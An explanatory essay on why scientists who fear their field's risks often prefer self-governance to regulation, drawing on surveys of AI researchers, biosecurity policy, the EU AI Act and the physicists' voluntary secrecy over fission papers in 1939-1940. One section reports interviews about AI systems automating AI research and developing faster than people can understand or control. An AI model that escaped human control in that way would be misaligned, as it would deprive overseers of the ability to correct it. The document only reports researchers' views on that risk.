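# Why scientists who fear their field's risks often prefer self-governance to regulation

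## Self-governance, regulation and why fear of a risk does not settle the choice

In nuclear physics, molecular biology and artificial intelligence (AI), some of the scientists who warned about the dangers of their own field also preferred to set its rules themselves rather than have a government set them. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in language technology, the field behind today's chatbots. Of those who took a side, 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 41% thought that governments should regulate the development and deployment of the field's systems, although the survey statement was meant to include support for any regulation at all.

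The 36% who saw the danger and the 59% who rejected regulation could be entirely different people, since the two figures add up to less than 100%. Other surveys of AI experts found broad support for regulation, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Many atomic scientists also asked for government control of their field in 1945. The thing to explain is therefore the preference gap, rather than a general dislike of law among scientists. This gap is the difference between how seriously researchers take a risk and how much binding control of it they support, and it is wide in some groups and absent in others.

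### Who makes the rule, and what happens to someone who breaks it

Self-governance means rules that researchers or their organisations set and enforce on themselves without being legally required to. In *Self-Governance in Science*, Maurer (2017) describes one case he worked on. In 2007 a business executive asked him to help companies that make artificial DNA write a private standard to keep them from accidentally selling smallpox genes to terrorists. Some firms fought the idea bitterly. No law required them to change their position, but they quickly did so once AstraZeneca, a large drug company, began to praise the idea. Maurer also writes that most scientists support self-governance, though he had never met one who came to the subject knowing much of its history.

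Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes and backs with legal penalties. The clearest case in American biology is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes the program as a partial exception in a country with no overarching federal law on laboratory safety, where privately funded research mostly falls outside federal policy.

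Many arrangements fall between self-governance and regulation. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, classifies them by how independent the rule-makers are of government and how much legal force their rules carry. Three of the intermediate forms matter here.

A funding condition binds only those who take a funder's money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of biomedical research, attaches one to genetic engineering. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an organisation that accepts NIH money for such work must follow NIH's safety guidelines in all its work of that kind, including projects that somebody else pays for. An organisation that breaks the guidelines can lose its grant. That is a serious threat to a university and no threat to a company that never applied for one. (NIH released a draft replacement for the guidelines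 in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.)

The same limit appears in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly, experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. It only strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that refusing may count against them if they later apply for funds. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a statute.

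In licensed professions such as medicine and law, the state gives a body of practitioners the power to license newcomers. Ogus gives an economic argument for this arrangement: practitioners know the work, so they can write and enforce rules more cheaply than an outside agency could. But they can also use the power to keep competitors out, and he cites studies that found inflated earnings among lawyers and dentists. Research physicists and AI researchers need no such licence, and when they talk of governing themselves, they usually mean something with much less legal force than a medical board.

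The law can also back industry standards. Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, a company whose high-risk AI system meets an officially recognised technical standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements. Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft these standards through private European bodies, while officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, attend as observers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a system's compliance has to show that it does not meet the requirements.

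### Research, publication and products

A rule can apply to doing the research, publishing it, or using and selling what comes out of it, and a scientist may want law for one of these but not another. Some respondents to the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues objected to the question about regulation because their answer depended on whether it was about development or deployment.

The EU AI Act regulates products. It exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research, as well as most research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. An academic who never sells anything could therefore support the whole Act without having to change their own research. Controls on research, by contrast, apply to the work itself. They range from safety precautions to a moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed halt to a defined kind of work, usually until some condition is met.

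Controls on publication raise a separate objection because they are a form of censorship. Sam Weiss Evans (2016), in *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, describes how the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 automatically classified knowledge about nuclear weapons, wherever it came from. The government took the opposite approach to the rest of science. A directive from the White House (1985) made it policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and to use classification for any exceptions.

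Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, observe that the scientific community acknowledges the risks of dual-use research, which could serve very beneficial or very harmful ends, but generally opposes heavy government control of its publication. They cite a 2005 paper in *Science* on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 to 100 million people. A federal advisory board voted unanimously for publication, and the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. Scientists left to themselves do sometimes withhold findings, however. When researchers found a new botulinum toxin with no known antitoxin, they agreed to withhold its genetic sequence. The sequence was published in 2015, after tests had shown that an existing antitoxin worked.

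The American policy of July 2026 also treats experiments and publication differently. It cuts off funding for dangerous experiments but only suggests that journals consider stricter review of papers in the area.

### When a law is worth having

Suppose a scientist knows which of these activities frightens her. Does the fear commit her to wanting a law? Evans and colleagues state the simple argument that it does: regulation is justified in principle if the expected costs of leaving the research unregulated outweigh the expected benefits of leaving it unregulated. They think this too crude. One trouble with it is that it has no explicit place for how much of the harm a particular law would prevent, or for harm that the law itself might cause. Five quantities bring these in:

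- p is the chance of catastrophe under self-governance.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- r is the fraction of the risk that the law removes.
- d is the fraction that the law adds back, for example by moving the work to less careful places.
- C is the cost of the law, including the good research that it prevents.

Under self-governance the expected loss is p × L. The law takes away the fraction r and puts back the fraction d, which leaves p × L × (1 − r + d). The difference between the two is the saving, and the law is worth having if the saving exceeds the cost:

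p × L × (r − d) > C

Each term is open to argument. Evans and colleagues give reasons to think that researchers underestimate p. The risk of misuse often depends on security matters outside a biologist's expertise, sometimes on classified information, and publication advances careers. A rule with gaps in its coverage has a small r. The American policy of 2026 restricts federal money for work in countries with weak oversight, which closes one route by which d might rise, but it cannot stop others from paying for the same work there. C includes projects that nobody forbids, because researchers who cannot predict what an agency will call dangerous tend to avoid harmless work as well.

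Three hypothetical researchers are considering the same law. Each estimates that it would cost 0.5% of L and remove a fifth of the risk. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe, p | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Fraction of risk removed, r | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fraction added back, d | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Saving as a share of L, p × (r − d) | 1% | 0.25% | 0.2% |
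| Cost as a share of L | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Supports the law? | Yes | No | No |

Ben is as frightened as Ana and differs from her only in expecting the law to push most of the risk elsewhere. Cleo has no objection to the law's design but thinks the catastrophe unlikely. A head count would put Ben and Cleo on the same side, though his fear is five times hers. If L is a million deaths, Ana expects the law to save 10,000 lives, with downsides equivalent to 5,000 deaths, while Ben expects it to save 2,500 lives and Cleo 2,000.

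Ben would change his mind only if he put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, whereas the threshold is 2.5% for anyone who shares Ana's view of the law. If Ben came to think that the law added back the full 20%, no amount of fear would change his mind.

The result is sensitive to C, and setting C as a fixed share of L favors opponents of the law when L is very large. If L is the death of eight billion people, 0.5% of it is 40 million lives, and it is hard to see how a law on research could do that much harm unless it blocked discoveries of comparable value. Once C falls below 0.2% of L, both Ben and Cleo switch sides. As C approaches zero, the choice depends only on whether r is bigger than d. So a scientist who seriously fears human extinction and still opposes a law must also hold a fairly strong belief, either that the law would add about as much risk as it removed or that it would forfeit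 enormous benefits. Otherwise the objection has to rest on something the calculation leaves out.

### Who bears the loss and who may decide

The inequality is open to such objections because it leaves out who bears the loss and who has the right to decide. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, uses the same kind of arithmetic (a one-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths equates to 100 certain deaths) and then asks who gets to accept such a risk. Under an old rule of English law, a landowner who keeps something dangerous must pay for the damage if it escapes. But no compensation could shift the loss from a catastrophic experiment back onto the people who ran it, so everyone bears the risk.

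Johnson's most striking example is a particle collider that an American government laboratory started up in 2000. One risk model had put the chance of creating a hypothetical particle that might eventually destroy the Earth at no more than one in 10,000; the physicists who assessed the danger later revised that limit to one in 100,000. These were upper limits, not estimates, and nobody serious thought the danger was large. But when American regulators deal with private companies, they often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, whereas here the Department of Energy was judging its own experiment. Government control does not by itself separate the people who decide from the people who want the result, and Johnson would have the courts review such decisions.

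Concerns about who has the right to decide can also be a reason to oppose state control. Evans and colleagues point out that authoritarian governments routinely defend censorship by citing the dangers of what they suppress. A biologist might accept that a law on publication would do more good than harm and still deny that officials should have that power. Her neighbour might think the law would do more harm than good, but still believe that people who live near a laboratory should have a say in what goes on there.

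### Five candidate explanations

Five explanations could account for a preference gap.

- Researchers may distrust regulators and expect them to restrict too much, since an agency takes the blame for a disaster and, as Evans and colleagues note, gets little credit for a discovery that it allowed.
- They may believe in professional autonomy, the claim that the members of a field should decide what work is done and how.
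- They may be under competitive pressure, and fear that a rule binding one laboratory, company or country will hand the work to a rival.
- They may have differing threat models, meaning different accounts of how the harm would come about (by accident, misuse, a rival state or the technology itself), so that a law which answers one person's fear does nothing for another's.
- They may be attempting pre-emption by self-governance, adopting voluntary rules in order to make a law seem unnecessary, and edie's *The role of self-regulation* describes less government involvement as a primary objective of many such schemes in industry.

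## What surveys show about researchers' fears and their support for regulation

Attitudes to regulation differ between the groups of AI researchers surveyed. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 59% of the language-technology researchers who took a side opposed government regulation of their field's systems. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed AI experts in 2024 and found that more of them worried the US government would regulate AI too little than too much (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*).

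A rough estimate from the 2022 figures is that between 15% and 28% of respondents both fear a catastrophe and oppose laws against it. Neither result gives this number directly.

The large surveys date from 2022 to 2024, before more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for government help in July 2026. They are therefore weaker evidence of what researchers think now.

### How many researchers fear a catastrophe

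The share of researchers who report fearing a catastrophe depends mostly on how the question is asked. In the 2022 survey, 36% called a nuclear-scale catastrophe "plausible". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to an open question put to AI researchers in June and July 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers concerned existential risk, defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, incorrect or inappropriate use in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and lost jobs in 7.1%.

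O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and in policy, but it is a fairly weak one because they asked each person for a single worry. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% may still worry most about deepfakes in the next election. The coders also filed some related fears under other headings: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to the 3.4% gives 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could count under up to three headings.

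The 36% figure is also hard to interpret, because some people call anything "plausible" that is not impossible, while others use the word only for what is fairly likely. The comparison with nuclear war probably lowered the figure, since some respondents wrote that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others found the idea ridiculous because they thought nobody would ever put an AI in charge of the launch button. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed more often than respondents overall.

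O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they distrust asking for probabilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. O'Donovan and colleagues think such questions treat researchers as privileged forecasters and hide how uncertain and divided they are. That may well be right, but whether a law is worth having depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which a ranking of worries doesn't estimate.

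Most of the researchers in the 2022 survey who thought a catastrophe plausible still expected their field to do more good than harm. Overall, 87% of respondents expected the field's future impact to be good on balance. Of these optimists, 32% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of the much smaller group of pessimists. Two years later, O'Donovan and colleagues similarly found that 87% of their respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. They also summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits.

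A researcher's fear of her field's risks does not reliably predict whether she will support regulation. Compared with a colleague who sees little danger, she has more to gain from a law that works, but also more to lose from one that slows the research down.

### How much regulation they want

The 2022 statement about regulation read: "The development and deployment of NLP systems should be regulated by governments." (NLP, or natural language processing, is the field's technical name.) Since 41% agreed, Michael and colleagues concluded that researchers were generally skeptical of regulation, but they warned against concluding much more. Respondents disagreed about what the statement covered. Some wanted to know whether it included general laws, such as those on energy use or data privacy, or only laws written for language technology.

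The instructions told anyone whose view was "depends, leaning negative" to choose "weakly disagree", so the 59% includes people who only leaned that way. Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what share of their colleagues would agree. The average guess was 35%, slightly too low, and 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would want regulation. Many researchers therefore thought their field was more opposed to government regulation than it was.

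It is unclear how well the sample represents the field. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 people who had published enough recent papers to qualify. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and more than a third of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter.

The Pew survey ran in the summer and autumn of 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues put the number of experts at 1,013. About 21% of the experts were unsure whether the US government would go too far or not far enough with regulation. More of the rest chose "not far enough" than "too far", so at least two in five of all the experts must have been mainly worried about too little regulation. Among the American public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans had the same worry.

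These two surveys cannot show whether researchers changed their minds between 2022 and 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, because they asked different groups different questions. Michael and colleagues asked a mostly academic group whether governments should regulate one branch of AI at all. McClain and colleagues asked a wider group, including people in companies, nonprofits and government, whether one particular government was likely to do too much or too little about AI in general. A researcher who wanted only a law against deepfakes could have leaned against regulation in the first survey and still worried about too little of it in the second. An expert at a nonprofit told the Pew interviewers that too much regulation would leave the country behind, and that having no guardrails at all was "wild".

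Researchers are fairly willing to accept specific rules. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Only a quarter said yes, and more than 65% wanted some constraint, either explicit permission from the creators or a way for them to opt out. Support for making explicit permission compulsory was almost as high among researchers in industry (43%) as among those in universities (47%). Two thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

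This is some evidence against a general dislike of binding rules, but it isn't very strong. A person can want companies to ask permission without having decided who should force them to, and "held responsible" could mean a lawsuit or merely a bad reputation. Copyright is also a very different concern from catastrophe. Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which would make it hard for any law to control who uses a dangerous model, because anyone could download a copy.

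The sample is large but covers only a small part of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 randomly chosen people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. The 7.6% response rate is based on the 7,595 who began the questionnaire. The researchers analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people invited, and 77% of those respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

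### Trust in governments and companies

A scientist who distrusts the government may prefer self-governance for that reason alone. Of the experts Pew surveyed, 53% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. A similar share, 55%, had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Because these percentages add up to 108%, at least 8% of the experts distrusted both, and the overlap could be far larger.

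Experts tended to want more regulation than they expected to get, even though most of them thought the government would do it badly. Opponents and supporters of a law can cite these answers against each other, because the experts lacked confidence in both government and companies.

Of the experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms, while the two groups had similar views of the government. Michael and colleagues found a similar split in 2022, when 82% of academics but only 58% of researchers in industry thought that private firms had too much influence over the field. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. People inside companies might know more about how careful their colleagues are, they might be defending their employer, or people who distrust companies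 might avoid working for them. None of the three surveys can distinguish between these explanations.

But employment in industry cannot explain most of the opposition to regulation in 2022, because only 22% of respondents worked for companies. Even if all of them had opposed regulation, more than half of the opponents would have worked elsewhere.

The comparison with the public is useful because the two groups feel so differently about AI.

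| | Researchers or experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **McClain and colleagues, 2024 (US public)** | | |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
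| **O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 (UK public, 2023)** | | |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Companies should need explicit permission to train on text or images | 47% (universities), 43% (industry) | 37% |

The British figures come from separate national surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues advise against comparing them precisely with their own results, because their respondents came from 92 countries. On training data, a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers, which probably explains why the public looks more permissive.

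The American public was more than three times as likely as the experts to be mainly concerned about AI, yet both groups leaned towards more regulation and both had little faith in the government. General alarm therefore doesn't seem to be what makes people want regulation. The two groups may agree on regulation partly because they share many specific worries. In each group, 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI systems, and 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information. The experts' greater optimism seems to come from the benefits they expect, so it need not make them less interested in rules against particular harms.

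### Whether the frightened researchers are the ones who oppose regulation

All of the figures so far describe groups, so they don't show whether the respondents who were afraid also supported regulation. The 2022 totals are consistent with all of the frightened respondents supporting it or all of them opposing it.

The correlation between answers about catastrophe and answers about regulation narrows this down. A correlation of 1 would mean that the respondents who agreed most strongly with one statement always agreed most strongly with the other, −1 would mean the reverse, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. Michael and colleagues show the correlation for every pair of statements as a coloured grid, and print numbers for the 20 strongest pairs taken from different parts of the questionnaire. The weakest of these correlations is 0.28. The statements about catastrophe and regulation were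 in different parts of the questionnaire and the pair is not on the list, so their correlation should lie between −0.28 and 0.28.

For two yes-or-no answers, the share of people who say yes to both is the product of the two totals plus a term that grows with the correlation, ρ:

share who fear a catastrophe and support regulation = 0.36 × 0.41 + ρ × √(0.36 × 0.64 × 0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.148 + 0.236ρ

The formula is only approximate here because the published correlations are based on a five-point answer scale instead of two options. For every 100 respondents, it gives these results:

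| | Fear a catastrophe, support regulation | Fear a catastrophe, oppose regulation | Support among the fearful | Support among the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most favourable case the totals allow | 36 | 0 | 100% | 8% |
| Correlation of 0.28 | 21 | 15 | 59% | 31% |
| No correlation | 15 | 21 | 41% | 41% |
| Correlation of −0.28 | 8 | 28 | 23% | 51% |
| Least favourable case the totals allow | 0 | 36 | 0% | 64% |

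Even at a correlation of 0.28, where fear does go with support for regulation, about two in five of the frightened respondents opposed it. So the preference gap in this sample did not come only from combining different people's answers. Most of the frightened respondents may still have wanted regulation, and researchers who feared a catastrophe could easily have been almost twice as likely to want it as those who did not.

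Michael and colleagues also looked for opinions that tend to occur together. One cluster, which they call "Concern about Fast Progress", includes the beliefs that human-level AI is an important subject, that the field is moving towards it, and that releasing easily misused systems is unethical. Support for regulation is not among the five strongest components of any of the four clusters they describe. This is only weak evidence that researchers saw regulation as a separate issue, because none of the four explains more than 12% of the variation in their answers.

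In the same survey, 59% of respondents agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways, and 59% opposed government regulation of the field. These totals alone show that at least about 18% of respondents held both views, since the two percentages add up to 118. The minimum is approximate because slightly different people declined to answer each question. This combination of views is close to what a supporter of self-governance believes, although the statement about misuse covers much more than catastrophes.

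In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, was inevitable. Of this group, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the other respondents. The group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These results do not establish that the researchers who fear AI most are the most eager to build it quickly, because 95% of the people who considered AGI inevitable named some other worry, and they could account for all of the enthusiasm for speed.

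### What kind of rule researchers object to

A single question about "regulation" doesn't show whether respondents have in mind a ban or a duty to file reports. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) explored this distinction in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked for other companies or nonprofits.

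The interviews were about AI systems that can do AI research and help build their own successors. Of the 25 participants, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that development would move too fast for people to understand or control. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release such systems, half thought companies would keep them for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

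Field and colleagues then asked about red lines, which they defined as limits that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from AI developers or governments. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. Twenty of the 25 had put automated AI research among the gravest risks, so the participants in this group very probably disagreed with each other too.

The objections were mostly practical. One was that nobody knows where to set the limit. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while a limit such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is very hard to measure. Another objection was that someone would have to verify that everyone complied, which a researcher at a frontier company called "a nightmare". Some participants thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control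 or more surveillance than they could justify.

Participants also worried that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. One frontier company researcher expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Field and colleagues mention competition between developers under the same heading, but none of the remarks they quote there is about rivals. Rivalry came up much more clearly in 12 of the interviews, where participants said companies would keep their best systems secret to preserve a lead over competitors.

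People who supported red lines recognised these difficulties too. A former frontier company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule is attractive because everyone can see whether it has been broken, which is harder to tell when an official or a company has to use judgement.

Many of the doubters preferred transparency, but it is unclear how many. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, while the results section reports five who clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. Both could be true, since a person can want transparency and thresholds, but only the second figure measures how many would choose one over the other. Both figures are rough in any case. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited 25, ten of them through professional contacts or other participants'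 recommendations. One person devised the categories for sorting the answers, and no second person checked them.

Among researchers who doubted red lines, the most common alternative suggestions included mandatory reports on progress in automating AI research and more outside visibility into the systems that companies use internally. A researcher at a nonprofit said they would "rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines". Mandatory reporting is regulation if a government requires it and penalises companies that don't comply, but a survey that asked only about red lines would have counted this researcher as an opponent of regulation.

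## The physicists who withheld papers on nuclear fission, 1939–1940

The researchers surveyed were giving opinions on rules that mostly did not exist yet. Nuclear physicists in 1939 and 1940 had to decide how to handle a danger in their own field when no government was offering to regulate it. Some of them tried to keep their results out of print so that Germany could not use them to build a bomb. The first attempt collapsed within about two months. The second began a year later and lasted until government secrecy replaced it. Both were forms of self-governance that restricted only publication, and the physicists who pushed hardest for secrecy also wanted the research to go faster.

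### Why the number of neutrons mattered

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If it also releases neutrons, they can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on in a chain reaction.

A chain reaction keeps going only if each fission causes at least one more on average. Many neutrons escape or end up in nuclei that do not split, so the number released determines what share can be lost. If each fission releases two neutrons, half of them must cause another fission, but if it releases three and a half, fewer than 30% need to. The true number is about 2.5, but in early 1939 nobody knew it, and only a few laboratories could measure it.

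### Szilard and Fermi

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, according to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought a chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and considered secrecy alien to science.

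In January 1939 Szilard made the same case at Columbia University in New York, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi, a recent refugee from Fascist Italy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if you might die of it.

Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming it would happen and taking precautions. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's later remark that they rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about "principles of action".

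On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a nuclear physics group in Paris. Joliot already knew Szilard and had offered him the use of new high-voltage equipment for an experiment (Joliot 1937). Szilard warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he asked for very little, calling the letter a precaution to explain a cable he might send later if physicists in America agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was studying fission but did not mention secrecy.

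No cable came, so in March Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski announced in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia.

Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and arranged for the journal to delay publication. Then he learned of the French note and concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected Joliot to change his mind, since the Americans would be reading French results without sharing their own.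 The two men left the decision to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, who was slow to make it.

### Joliot's refusal

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends tried to arrange the agreement. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

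The plan won a good deal of support. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep the secret, but he went along with the plan.

Joliot cabled back on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work on neutrons. Szilard replied that those neutrons were a harmless side effect, emitted a few seconds after fission. Within two days Joliot sent his final answer: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now". Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print. On 22 April *Nature* published the French group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission.

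Joliot explained his decision in a letter of 19 April. He accepted the principle of an agreement, but wrote that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question, and that newspapers had already described the energy fission might release. He said these were his only reasons.

Joliot's colleagues later remembered other reasons for refusing to withhold papers, according to Weart. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. If rivals published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed to them much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which was unprecedented and, as far as they knew, promoted by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.

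The later list is probably more complete, since few people would tell a competitor that they were afraid of losing to him. The fear of losing priority and the doubt that others would comply also reinforced each other, because a laboratory that kept quiet while another published would lose the credit without making the world any safer.

The April paper had quick effects, which Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) trace almost day by day in *Nuclear Fission*. On 24 April two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive, and by 29 April a German government conference had decided to secure the country's uranium. The same paper alarmed physicists in Britain, where a minister asked on 26 April for steps to obtain uranium from Belgium.

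Weart's claim that the secrecy effort came very close to success and "failed disastrously" seems a little strong. Badash and colleagues think there was no chance of suppressing news of fission itself, because independent groups tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time. American newspapers were discussing atomic explosions by the spring, and in June a German physicist, Siegfried Flügge, openly published a calculation of how violent one could be. A pact might have delayed the German programme by denying it one important measurement, though there is no good way to tell by how long, and it might also have delayed the British programme.

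### The committee of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most American scientists continued. In February 1940, Szilard withheld a paper of his own that concluded a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis.

In late April Szilard raised secrecy with the government's committee on uranium. Admiral Harold Bowen, who was there as an observer, suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary, without government involvement. The scientists governed themselves partly because the government had declined to regulate them.

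In spring 1940, Anderson and Fermi measured neutron absorption in graphite and found it very low. The result was especially sensitive because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when Pegram later made the same request.

The other result came from Louis Turner at Princeton, who sent Szilard a paper in late May about uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Turner predicted that in a reactor it would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

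The *Physical Review* nevertheless printed the first step of Turner's route on 15 June. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported making element 93, now called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had not seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. Voluntary secrecy could not stop authors from publishing a paper they did not know was dangerous, unless somebody else read it first.

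Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged for readers to screen papers. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account from 1945, Breit proposed a censorship committee at an April 1940 meeting of the National Research Council, part of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences. (Weart puts this at about the beginning of June.) The council set up a Reference Committee for all fields of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. He told Weart (1975), in *Gregory Breit*, that he had described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and that prejudice against Szilard had kept Szilard out of the group.

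An editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually circulated it by post to the other members, who included Pegram and Wigner, and then told the editor what they had decided. They cleared some papers as harmless and held others back. Neither the committee nor the editors had legal power to stop an author from publishing elsewhere.

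Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful, but adds that war work soon absorbed most physicists and reduced the flow of papers almost to nothing. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of new unclassified research. The committee's work was therefore hardest in its first year or so.

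### Did withholding the graphite result matter?

In 1976 Weart suggested that publishing the graphite measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon in January 1941, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which is rare and which they never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the same conventional explanation, that an error by the physicist Walther Bothe led Germany to drop graphite as a moderator.

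Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They translated the German reports, simulated Bothe's experiment on a computer, and concluded that his graphite was unsuitable because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin a reactor. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls as saying that Bothe measured correctly but that his "pure" graphite contained impurities.

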